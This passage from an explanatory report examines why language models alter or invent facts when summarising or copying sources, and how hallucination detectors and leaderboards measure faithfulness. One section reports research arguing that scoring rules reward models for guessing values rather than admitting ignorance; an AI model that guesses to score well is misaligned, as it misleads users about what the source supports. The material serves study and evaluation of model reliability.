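The models described in the previous section that damaged ledgers had every correct entry in their prompts. Researchers have looked for the causes of such errors in the way models generate text, in the components that carry information from the prompt to the output, and in the behaviour that training rewards. In some experiments they changed a model's internals and observed the effect, but much of the evidence is correlational.

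### A source value against a common one

Because a model generates each value again instead of copying it, both the source and the model's training affect the result. Suppose the kettle page offered a 13-month warranty. This is an unusual length, and "12-month warranty" is presumably far more common in the text that models learn from. When a model reaches the number, it gives every possible token a score and then turns the scores into probabilities. If 12 and 13 are the only serious candidates and each is a single token, the chance of writing the wrong one is

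$$P(12) = \frac{e^{z_{12}}}{e^{z_{12}} + e^{z_{13}}}$$

where $z_{12}$ and $z_{13}$ are the two scores. Each score is a sum of contributions from many parts of the model. In this invented example, training always adds 2 points to the score for 12, while the source adds a varying amount to the score for 13.

| Source adds to 13 | Training adds to 12 | Chance of writing 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.2% |
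| 3 | 2 | 27% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% |

In the middle row, 13 is still the more likely token, but software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would write 12 about a quarter of the time. Software that always picks the most likely token would get the first two rows right and the third wrong every time.

If the warranty really were 12 months, both influences would favour the same token, and even a model that barely used the source would get it right. Models are therefore most likely to get unusual values wrong, and a developer who tests on ordinary product pages could easily miss these errors.

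*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes a way to separate the influence of the source from that of the model's memory. The researchers run the model once with the source and once without it, and record the most likely tokens at each step. They treat tokens that appear in the source as knowledge from the source, and tokens that the model ranks highly without the source as a sign of remembered knowledge. A token can fit both descriptions, so the method is most informative when the source and the model's memory disagree.

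### Small risks in a long copy

Even a tiny risk per token adds up in a long document. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting each token wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 10,000-token copy is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. The table shows the chance for other lengths and error rates.

| Tokens copied | 1 in 10,000 wrong | 1 in 100,000 wrong | 1 in 1,000,000 wrong |
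|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

These rates are illustrative. As with claims in a summary, a flawless copy would be more likely if errors tended to occur together. Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because most tokens in a copy are almost certain, favoured by both the source and ordinary English. If all the risk fell on 100 digits among the 10,000 tokens, an average error rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of error for each digit. The chance of at least one error would still be about 10%, but any error would be in a figure.

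### Heads that copy from the source

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the source. Feed-forward networks then process the result, and researchers believe they store much of what the model learned in training.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that copy. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long and unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. In one needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. A head counted as copying a token if it gave the most attention to a token in the needle and the model then wrote that same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied, then

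$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

The researchers ran about 600 of these tests on each model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. The models came from four families. Only 3% to 6% of the heads had an average score above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's test score below 50, while disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. The output remained fluent, but a model with some retrieval heads disabled might mention the sandwich and leave out Dolores Park, and with all of them disabled it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Disabling retrieval heads also lowered Mistral 7B's scores by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles, but had little effect on exam questions that the model answered directly from memory.

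This intervention shows that models need these heads to repeat a text accurately, but not that ordinary hallucinations happen because the heads fail. Wu and colleagues found that the heads were inactive or only partly active when an intact model hallucinated, but this is partly true by definition. A head counts as active only if the model writes the token the head attends to, so any wrong word lowers the score, even if the head attended to the right one. More informatively, during hallucinations the heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carries little information.

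Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, repeated the test on newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4-mini, and found that the copying heads change from token to token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. They let the model choose each token, identified the heads that had copied it, disabled them and made the model choose again. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero as they disabled up to 20 heads per step, although other retrieval heads partly took over. Disabling a similar number of random heads, or of the heads that copied most often on average, reduced accuracy less.

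The procedure disables the heads that have just found the right word, so severe damage is unsurprising. But the experiment confirms that newer models depend on the same mechanism. Both studies used open-weight models, since outside researchers can't alter the internals of the leading commercial ones. The studies tested exact copying, so they are more relevant to quotations and format conversion than to paraphrase.

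### The balance between source and memory

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured the use of the source and the use of memory separately in Llama 2 7B, with hand-labelled responses from *RAGTruth*. For the source, they took the tokens that each head attended to most and calculated how similar their internal representations were to that of the token the model wrote. For memory, they compared the model's predictions just before and just after each feed-forward network:

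$$\text{memory score} = \text{JSD}\big(q(x_{\text{before}}) \,\|\, q(x_{\text{after}})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal state, $q$ turns it into probabilities for the next token, and JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The researchers take a large difference as a sign that the network has added a lot of remembered information.

Of the 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher source scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. In the later layers, memory scores were higher in hallucinated responses. Because these are correlations, Sun and colleagues also added noise to the attention of the copying heads and amplified the feed-forward networks they suspected of contributing to hallucination. Both changes affected the model's predictions for truthful responses much more than the same changes to other components did.

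The researchers also tried the reverse, strengthening the copying heads and weakening those networks whenever a hallucination seemed likely. Comparisons judged by GPT-4o suggested that this reduced hallucinations somewhat. According to their analysis, the heads often found the right information, but the model lost it before writing its answer.

Later studies support only part of this account. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated the same kinds of scores for Qwen3-0.6B as it answered questions about company reports. Hallucinated passages again had lower source scores and, in the later layers, higher memory scores, but the researchers did not find the link between source scores and copying heads that Sun and colleagues had reported. They also did not intervene in the model, which is very small by current standards.

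Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found a pattern that seems to contradict *ReDeEP*. They had Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B write reports from up to 15 documents, citing a document by number after each statement. They examined each model's internal state as it wrote each number. In both models, the feed-forward networks made larger contributions when the citation was correct.

The two findings may be compatible. Dassen and colleagues measured the size of a network's contribution, while Sun and colleagues measured how much it changed the predicted words, and choosing a document number is a different task from stating a fact. Memory may also help a model use its source. A model that has learned that a drug's usual dose is 100 mg may more easily pick out the document that gives this dose, but the same knowledge could lead it to write 100 mg when the document gives 10 mg. The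 *FACTUM* results are only correlations, based on 93 wrong citations from the smaller model and 107 from the larger one, and another language model decided which citations were wrong.

### Looking back at the source

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used a simpler measure that doesn't involve memory. It compares a head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the text that the model has already written:

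$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

$A_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average attention per prompt token, and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the average per token of the output so far. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the ratios from every head of Llama 2 7B, using only answers to questions. On summaries, it ranked a supported passage above an unsupported one about 85% of the time. The measure is still a reference point for newer work such as *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring models through their attention.

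The direction of cause is unclear. A model may hallucinate because it attends too little to the source, or it may attend less because it has begun a sentence that it can't finish from the source. Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to choose between eight possible continuations at each stage of a summary. On 1,000 news articles, the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The ratio is therefore useful, but this result doesn't settle the cause, because choosing between continuations doesn't change the model's attention.

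### The middle of the source

Attention can also depend on where a fact appears. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested whether models summarise the middle of a long source less faithfully than the beginning and end. They used six datasets of news and scientific texts. For four of these, models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B summarised 100 sources, each made up of five documents or sections. The detector MiniCheck compared every summary sentence with every document, and the researchers matched each sentence to the document that supported it best, so that a document didn't score badly just because the summary barely mentioned it.

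In those four datasets, the scores generally formed a U shape, with the middle documents lowest. There were exceptions elsewhere, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which appears in only one dataset and did better on the middle documents than on those at the ends. A weakness of the matching method is that it counts an invented sentence against one of the documents even if the sentence has no basis in any of them.

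Rearranging the documents is a better test of whether position affects faithfulness, because the content stays the same. Wan and colleagues placed the most important documents at the top, in the middle or at the bottom, and compared the faithfulness of GPT-4o's summaries.

| Dataset | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
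| MultiNews | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position in two datasets and the best in two others. The average score across all five was 80.9 for the top and 80.6 for the middle, so the experiment offers little support for a general weakness in the middle. The large advantage for the bottom in SummHay, where sources average about 88,000 words, suggests that order matters more in very long sources. Rearranging the sections of a scientific paper may also cause problems by breaking up the argument. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently to position.

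### The end of the summary

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, looked at positions in the output instead. Four models summarised Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the summaries were up to 30% as long as the articles. The researchers divided each summary into fifths, broke its sentences into individual facts and used a program to score from 0 to 1 how well the article supported each fact. The table shows average scores over the eight article lengths for two of the models.

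| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed a decline like Llama's, but Mistral did not. Llama's summaries of scientific papers and government reports also got worse towards the end. A different evaluation method rated Llama's long Wikipedia summaries as 79% to 87% faithful, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean that 38% of the facts were wrong.

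Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with human-written ones to test whether scores fall at the end because summaries naturally close with looser, more general statements. The human summaries scored lower in the middle but recovered by the end, whereas Llama's fell below 0.6.

The researchers suspect that models rely more on their own output as a summary gets longer. Llama gave almost four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, while Mistral's attention was spread fairly evenly. This fits the lookback results, but comparing two models gives only weak evidence of a cause.

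Two of the remedies they tried suggest that the decline may have more to do with writing at length than with interference from memory. On 7,000-token articles, the last fifth of Llama's summaries scored 0.64. When the model summarised each article in separate chunks and merged the results, that score rose to 0.75, about the same as in the rest of the summary. A decoding method designed to balance the source against memory improved the first four fifths but left the last at 0.64. However, working in chunks also shortens the text the model reads at once, which could explain the improvement.

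### Training on summaries with unsupported facts

Training determines which tokens are likely, and some older summarisation systems learned from examples that contained hallucinations. The four systems that Maynez and colleagues tested had learned from journalists' sentences, which often contained information that was not in the article. A system trained to imitate such sentences does better on its training data if it adds a plausible first name or date, because the journalist often did so. The four systems hallucinated about as often as the journalists had.

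This match is suggestive, but testing the explanation would require training the same system once on the original summaries and once on corrected ones, then comparing the results. It is also unclear how much the explanation applies to today's chatbots, which learn from a far wider range of text and from ratings of their answers. Companies rarely publish the summaries they use in training.

### Rewards for guessing

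In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues argue that models guess partly because most tests reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect $p$ points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so guessing is always at least as good. If a wrong answer cost $c$ points, the expected score from guessing would be

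$$p - (1 - p)c$$

which is positive only if $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of three points, for example, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues mainly considered questions answered from memory, but their argument also applies well when a supplied text lacks the requested value. If a test marks an empty warranty field as a failure, a model loses nothing by writing 12, and a schema that requires a number adds to the pressure to guess. But if the page gives a 13-month warranty, guessing has no advantage, because copying the number earns the point. Rewards for guessing therefore can't explain why a model given a bill for £17.50 writes £71.50.

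Summaries fall somewhere in between. People who rate summaries without checking the source might prefer more detailed ones, and so reward invented details. This extension of the argument is plausible but needs its own evidence. Benchmarks such as FACTS Grounding, by contrast, penalise unsupported claims.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested how models decide whether to answer at all. They used ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, and three sets of questions. One set had no source text. Another had passages that didn't always contain the answer, and in the third, unanswerable questions lacked a document needed to work out the answer. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers calculated

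$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer, and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the score of the likeliest token that would begin a phrase such as "Insufficient evidence". The model tends to answer if $\Delta$ is zero or higher.

This happened for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. But $\Delta$ was generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models' internal states contained some information about the missing answer, though it was often too weak to stop them from answering.

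The researchers traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promoted an answer tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention. Strengthening the answer-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary refusals. Strengthening the abstention-promoting ones had little effect on unsupported answers, even at a thousand times their normal strength.

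These interventions help explain how a model ends up answering when it shouldn't, including when it has a passage to read. They don't show whether rewards for guessing caused this behaviour. Testing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

### Why reasoning models often score worse

In early 2025, Vectara compared DeepSeek's V3, which answers directly, with its R1, which reasons in writing first. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so the comparison is cleaner than most. Bao, Xu and Mendelevitch found in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* that R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, much higher than V3's. Vectara's detector HHEM and the FACTS Grounding evaluation method both showed the gap. R1 also produced more borderline cases.

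In a follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Xu and Mendelevitch give V3's rate as 3.9% and argue that reasoning is probably not the main cause. They suggest that R1 "overhelps" by adding correct information that isn't in the article. *FaithBench* classes such additions as benign hallucinations, but they still break Vectara's rule against outside knowledge. To check the detector, Vectara examined 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had accepted one model's summary of an article and rejected the other's. Pairs chosen this way can show what kinds of errors separate the models, but they can't confirm the overall rates.

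If overhelping is the explanation, the cause may be the additional training that turned V3's base model into R1, rather than the reasoning text that R1 writes. R1 differs from V3 in both respects, so comparing the models can't show which difference is responsible.

Later studies disagree about the effect of reasoning. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared eight prompting strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets. Prompts that told ordinary models to reason made summaries better overall but less faithful. Models with built-in reasoning generally wrote summaries that were more faithful but worse overall, though too much reasoning led to what the researchers call "creative gap-filling". *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) tested 28 models on conversations such as interviews and medical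 consultations. Reasoning models wrote more complete and concise summaries than ordinary models of similar size, but reasoning increased the risk of hallucination.

Several well-known reasoning models did badly on Vectara's leaderboard, but reasoning models appear at both ends of the FACTS Grounding results, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model unfaithful.

A long stretch of reasoning could introduce errors because it places text the model wrote between the source and the summary, and a mistake in that text can carry over into the final answer. Wu and colleagues also found that disabling retrieval heads badly damaged step-by-step reasoning, because the model has to keep returning to the prompt for information. It could pick up the wrong detail each time it does so. More complete summaries may also contain more claims, and so more chances for error. To separate these effects, researchers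 could run the same model with reasoning on and off, and compare errors per claim as well as per summary.

### Which explanations have the best support

A model generates every token anew and can get any of them wrong. This is the most certain explanation because it follows directly from how language models work. It explains why errors are possible and become more likely in longer outputs, but not why models of the same design differ so much.

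Of the explanations that rest on experiments, copying failures have the best support. Two research teams disabled the attention heads involved in copying in several model families, and each time the models stopped copying accurately. It is still uncertain how often these heads fail in an intact model.

Faithfulness declined towards the end of long summaries in three of four models and, for Llama, in four kinds of text. Working in chunks largely removed this decline. The evidence that models neglect the middle of their input is weaker, because the pattern was inconsistent when the researchers moved the important documents.

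Interference from memory is a convincing explanation for particular errors, such as when a model replaces an unusual date in the source with a familiar one. It is less convincing as a general theory of hallucination, because the main interventions used Llama 2 and the *FACTUM* results suggest that memory can also help.

The training explanations rank lower for current models. Reference summaries with unsupported claims probably explain many of the errors seen in 2020, but there is little public evidence about the data used to train today's systems. Rewards for guessing are a good explanation for why models invent values for empty fields but a poor one for why they alter existing values, and the evidence that they cause either error is indirect. The case for reasoning as a separate cause is weakest, because studies conflict on whether it makes summaries more or less faithful.

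## How are unsupported or altered facts detected?

A wrong price in a summary looks just like a right one, so finding it means comparing the summary with its source. People are slow at this and miss things, and a company that produces thousands of summaries will usually rely on a detector, a program or model that judges whether the source supports an output. Detectors work in several ways, and each handles this faulty sentence about the kettle page differently:

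> The Alder K2 costs £49 and comes with a 12-month warranty.

The first half gives the old price as the current one, which contradicts the page. The second half adds a warranty that the page doesn't mention.

### Comparing names and numbers

The simplest detector lists the names and numbers in the summary and searches the source for each one. Like the search for extracted values described earlier, it catches the invented warranty but misses the old price. It takes little compute and is good at catching invented names. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people annotate faithfulness, includes a summary that credited cloud services to Saffron Edge, a company the source never mentioned.

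Rewording causes false alarms. If the page offered a 12-month warranty and the summary called it "one-year", the search would find no match. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, a survey of more than 40 studies, also point out that comparing names helps less when the error is not in a name. If a summary wrongly claimed that the kettle boils slowly, every name and number in it could still be right.

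### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and classifies the second as implied by the first, contradicted by it, or neither. For the faulty sentence, it should classify the price as contradicted and the warranty as neither. It can classify the price correctly only if its input shows that £49.00 is crossed out.

General entailment models were poor at judging summaries, so in 2020 the developers of FactCC trained one specially. They made their training examples automatically, for instance by swapping names or adding a negation to correct sentences. SummaC followed in 2022 and compares every summary sentence $s_j$ with every source sentence $d_i$. One version keeps the best match for each of the $m$ summary sentences and averages them:

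$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i P(d_i \vDash s_j)$$

Checking a summary sentence against one part of the source at a time can penalise a correct sentence that draws on several parts. "The two ratings average 4 out of 5" follows from the reviews by Priya and Tom together, but neither review implies it alone. Averaging the sentence scores can also hide an error. If nine sentences score 0.95 and a false one scores 0.05, the summary still scores 0.86.

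HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, also gives each summary a single score. Its open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, is small, at 110 million parameters, and was trained partly on data from *RAGTruth*. The leaderboard now uses a commercial version, HHEM-2.3, to which test results for the open version may not apply. A single score also doesn't show what is wrong with a summary. *CHI* (2026) proposes separate scores for names, relations and quantities because a summary with three wrong names can get the same single score as one with three wrong numbers, although the two need different remedies.

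### Asking questions

Another type of detector generates questions from the summary and answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from the source. For the faulty sentence, the questions might be how much the kettle costs and how long the warranty lasts. The summary's answers are £49 and 12 months. The page should give £39 for the price and no answer about the warranty, so both errors show up and a reader can see exactly where the texts disagree.

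The method depends on two models working correctly. If the question-answering model also picks the crossed-out price, the answers match and the error goes undetected. The comparison of answers can also fail. FEQA, an early system from 2020, counted shared words, so it could treat "£39" and "39 pounds" as different. A later system, QAFactEval, improved the questions and the comparison, and gained 14% on a standard benchmark.

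Lamsiyah and colleagues consider question-based detectors the most effective tools for checking consistency, though they take a lot of resources to run. It is unclear whether they are still the most effective, because the detector tests on *FaithBench* and VeriGray, described below, did not include them.

### Checking one claim at a time

A detector can instead split the sentence into two claims, "The Alder K2 costs £49" and "The Alder K2 comes with a 12-month warranty", and check each against the page. This shows which claim is wrong, and the detector won't miss a false claim just because the other is correct.

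MiniCheck (2024) is a family of small models built for such checks and trained largely on examples generated by larger models. *FaithLens* (2025) presents an eight-billion-parameter successor that also outputs explanations for its verdicts. These small detectors are attractive mainly for their low cost. In the paper's comparison, FaithLens cost $0.10 to run, GPT-5.2 cost $15.30 and OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 cost $140.60.

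Checking a summary claim by claim also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in about 18% of ten-claim summaries in which every claim is supported.

Splitting the text into claims can also go wrong, because a language model usually does it. A claim such as "It costs £49" can't be checked on its own if the model hasn't replaced "it" with the product's name.

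### Asking a language model to judge

The most flexible method is to give a general-purpose model the source, the summary and a definition of hallucination, and ask for a verdict. The model needs no special training and can explain its verdict, for example by noting that £49.00 is crossed out. But Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that verdicts can change between prompts or even between runs.

Tests of prompts for LLM judges have given conflicting results. Bao and colleagues found that four OpenAI models judged *FaithBench* summaries less accurately with a step-by-step prompt from FACTS Grounding than with a simple one, and they suspect that the models' reasoning led to wrong judgements. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used a different FACTS Grounding prompt, and GPT-4o did slightly better with it than with the alternative.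 A prompt that works for one judge should therefore be retested before it is used with another.

### Balanced accuracy, and why *FaithBench* scores are so low

Ordinary accuracy is a misleading measure of a detector. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, a detector that approves everything is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore report balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faulty outputs flagged}}{\text{all faulty outputs}} + \frac{\text{sound outputs accepted}}{\text{all sound outputs}}\right)$$

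A detector that approves everything gets 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Bao and colleagues found that most detectors did little better than chance on *FaithBench*. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.0%, and GPT-4o scored 56.2% with a simple prompt. The best result was 62.3%, from RAGAS, a tool that splits summaries into claims and uses GPT-4o to check them. For nine of the 13 detectors in their error analysis, more than 70% of the mistakes were clear, unwanted hallucinations that the detector had accepted.

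Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on *FaithBench* and three other datasets. They left out the *FaithBench* summaries labelled benign or questionable, which should have made the task easier. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy when it judged the whole summary at once.

| Detector | AggreFact | *RAGTruth* summaries | TofuEval | *FaithBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
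| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

Every detector did worst on *FaithBench*, largely because Bao and colleagues chose passages for which five detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, at least two are wrong, so their average accuracy on it can't exceed 60%. With a four-to-one split, the limit is 80%. The five included HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o with a different prompt, so the choice of passages partly explains their low scores. MiniCheck wasn't one of the five, but its score still fell by more than 20 points, so the passages seem to be hard for other detectors too.

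The *FaithBench* scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a detector would be right about an ordinary news summary. They are more useful for comparing detectors on subtle errors. AggreFact scores may instead overstate detectors' accuracy, because the summaries come from models older than ChatGPT, and those models' mistakes may be easier to spot.

Whether splitting summaries into claims improves detection depends on the detector. Splitting raised HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* from 52.6% to 66.7%, but lowered MiniCheck 7B's average score over all four datasets from 73.5% to 71.2%.

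### FaithJudge: learning from errors in other summaries

Tamber and colleagues' own detector, FaithJudge, gives the judging model the source, the new summary, and other models' summaries of the same source in which people have already marked the errors. The annotations show which words are wrong, which part of the source they relate to and how serious the error is. For the kettle summary, the model might be given an earlier summary in which an annotator had marked "£49" as the old price.

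To test this, the researchers gave the judge, o3-mini-high, nine annotated summaries of each *FaithBench* article and had it assess the tenth. They ran a similar test on *RAGTruth*, which also contains answers to questions and descriptions of businesses written from JSON data. The table compares the judge's balanced accuracy without and with the annotated examples.

| Test | Without examples | With examples |
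|---|---|---|
| *FaithBench*, clear cases only | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| *FaithBench*, benign and questionable counted as errors | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| *RAGTruth* summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| *RAGTruth* answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| *RAGTruth* descriptions from JSON | 75.1% | 85.1% |

FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81.3%) and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones (86.7%). The 84.0% is the average of these two rates. FaithJudge was much less predictable on the 84 benign cases, of which it flagged 34.

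The examples may help by showing the judge which parts of a particular article models get wrong, or by showing it how strict the annotators were. The second would improve agreement with these annotators without making the judge better at finding errors.

Tamber and colleagues show how strict the resulting judge, FaithJudge, can be. An article about an explosion at a chemical plant described a substance as "reportedly carcinogenic", and a summary by Grok 3 dropped "reportedly". FaithJudge flagged this change, and also flagged the statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", because the plant had only been planned for that city. Ding and colleagues, who used the same article for VeriGray, would accept almost the same wording under some readings of the date in the sentence. The article uses the word "relocate", so the second flag is debatable.

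FaithJudge's main limitation is that people must first annotate several summaries of each source. This is practical for a benchmark, where dozens of models summarise the same articles, but not for someone who wants to check one summary of a new report.

### The FaithJudge leaderboard

Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) listed 46 models as of 25 July 2025. Each model produced 511 responses, and the hallucination rate is the share that the judge marked as faulty. According to Tamber and colleagues, faulty responses include invalid ones, such as those that fail to summarise the article at all.

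| Model | All responses | *FaithBench* summaries | *RAGTruth* summaries | Descriptions from JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | 19.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 25.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | 36.1% | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 14.1% | 38.9% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 (high) | 18.6% | 43.1% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
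| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4% | 44.4% | 12.7% | 51.3% |

The last column is most relevant to people who work with structured data. Llama 3.1 8B was only slightly worse than GPT-4.1 at summarising the *RAGTruth* articles, but more than half of its descriptions of businesses contained an error. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. When three models judged the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini itself found 31 faulty, o3-mini-high found 52 and Llama 4 Maverick found 71, so the hallucination rate is anywhere from 6% to 14%. The rankings varied less. All three judges also assessed responses by o3-mini-high and Llama 4 Maverick, and they ranked the three models in the same order, except that Gemini placed itself second, two responses behind o3-mini-high, while the other judges placed it first.

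FaithJudge's ranking of the ten *FaithBench* models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking than Vectara's older leaderboard was. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order from the annotators when all types of hallucination counted, while the older leaderboard reversed 16. Part of the difference may be because the older leaderboard also included many easier articles.

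Using several judges, as Google DeepMind does for FACTS Grounding, does not always improve verdicts. Tamber and colleagues found that a majority vote raised balanced accuracy on *RAGTruth* summaries from 84.9% to 88.0%, but on the clear *FaithBench* cases o3-mini-high alone did better than the vote.

### Detectors on VeriGray

Ding and colleagues tested detectors on single sentences instead of whole summaries. They left out sentences that were ambiguous or depended on outside knowledge, so the remaining labels should be clearer than those in *FaithBench*. The last column of this table shows the share of supported sentences that each detector wrongly flagged, calculated from the published balanced accuracy and the share of errors caught.

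| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Errors caught | Sound sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 81.4% | 69.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 67.9% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.9% | 64.8% | 7.0% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 61.8% | 27.9% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2% | 23.0% | 0.6% |
| ReDeEP | 57.6% | 67.9% | 52.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 and ReDeEP, the method based on a model's internal signals, have similar balanced accuracy but opposite faults. DeepSeek-V3 missed most of the errors but almost never raised a false alarm. ReDeEP caught as many errors as GPT-5 did but flagged more than half of the sentences without errors. Which fault is worse depends on whether missing an error matters more than the time a person spends checking false alarms.

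GPT-5 had two possible advantages. It was one of the five models whose disagreements prompted the annotators to recheck their labels, and they may sometimes have changed labels to match its answers. The version with access to web pages searched those the annotators had saved, which is much easier than searching the open web.

### Statements that are true but not in the source

When a sentence needed outside knowledge, the judges on VeriGray mostly accepted it as faithful. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this weakness directly in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They added a short description to a name in correct news summaries. If a summary mentioned Belfast, the true addition might be "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one "a city in America". Neither was in the article. Their 1,336 summaries included some with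 true additions, some with false ones and some with none.

The judge had to decide whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was factually correct, so the right answer for a true addition was "unfaithful but factual". The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the right pair of answers.

| Summary | Direct verdict | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False addition | 95% | 94% |
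| True addition | 41% | 22% |
| No addition | 51% | 73% |

GPT-4o identified some of the remaining 59% of true additions but wrongly labelled them false. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have made it more lenient, since it accepted more of the sound summaries but also more of the true additions. In one case, its response described "home nation of the United Kingdom" as a correct but irrelevant description of Scotland, and then labelled the summary faithful.

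Qi and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that GPT-4o made with true additions (correct details that the article doesn't contain) when reasoning step by step. In 19 of them, the model found no hallucination because it either relied on facts from its training or treated the added detail as if it came from the article. A larger model may be more prone to this because it has learned more facts. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters labelled 18% of the true additions correctly, compared with 34% for the version with seven billion.

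All the additions had the same artificial form, and GPT-4o is an old model, so current judges may do better. The result still matters for medical or legal summaries, where a checker needs to find plausible details that came from outside the record.

A test of factual correctness can have the opposite problem and penalise correct elaborations. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such elaborations from a set of answers, the share of correct answers wrongly labelled as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Anyone choosing a detector therefore needs to know which of the two standards it applies.

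### The detectors of 2026

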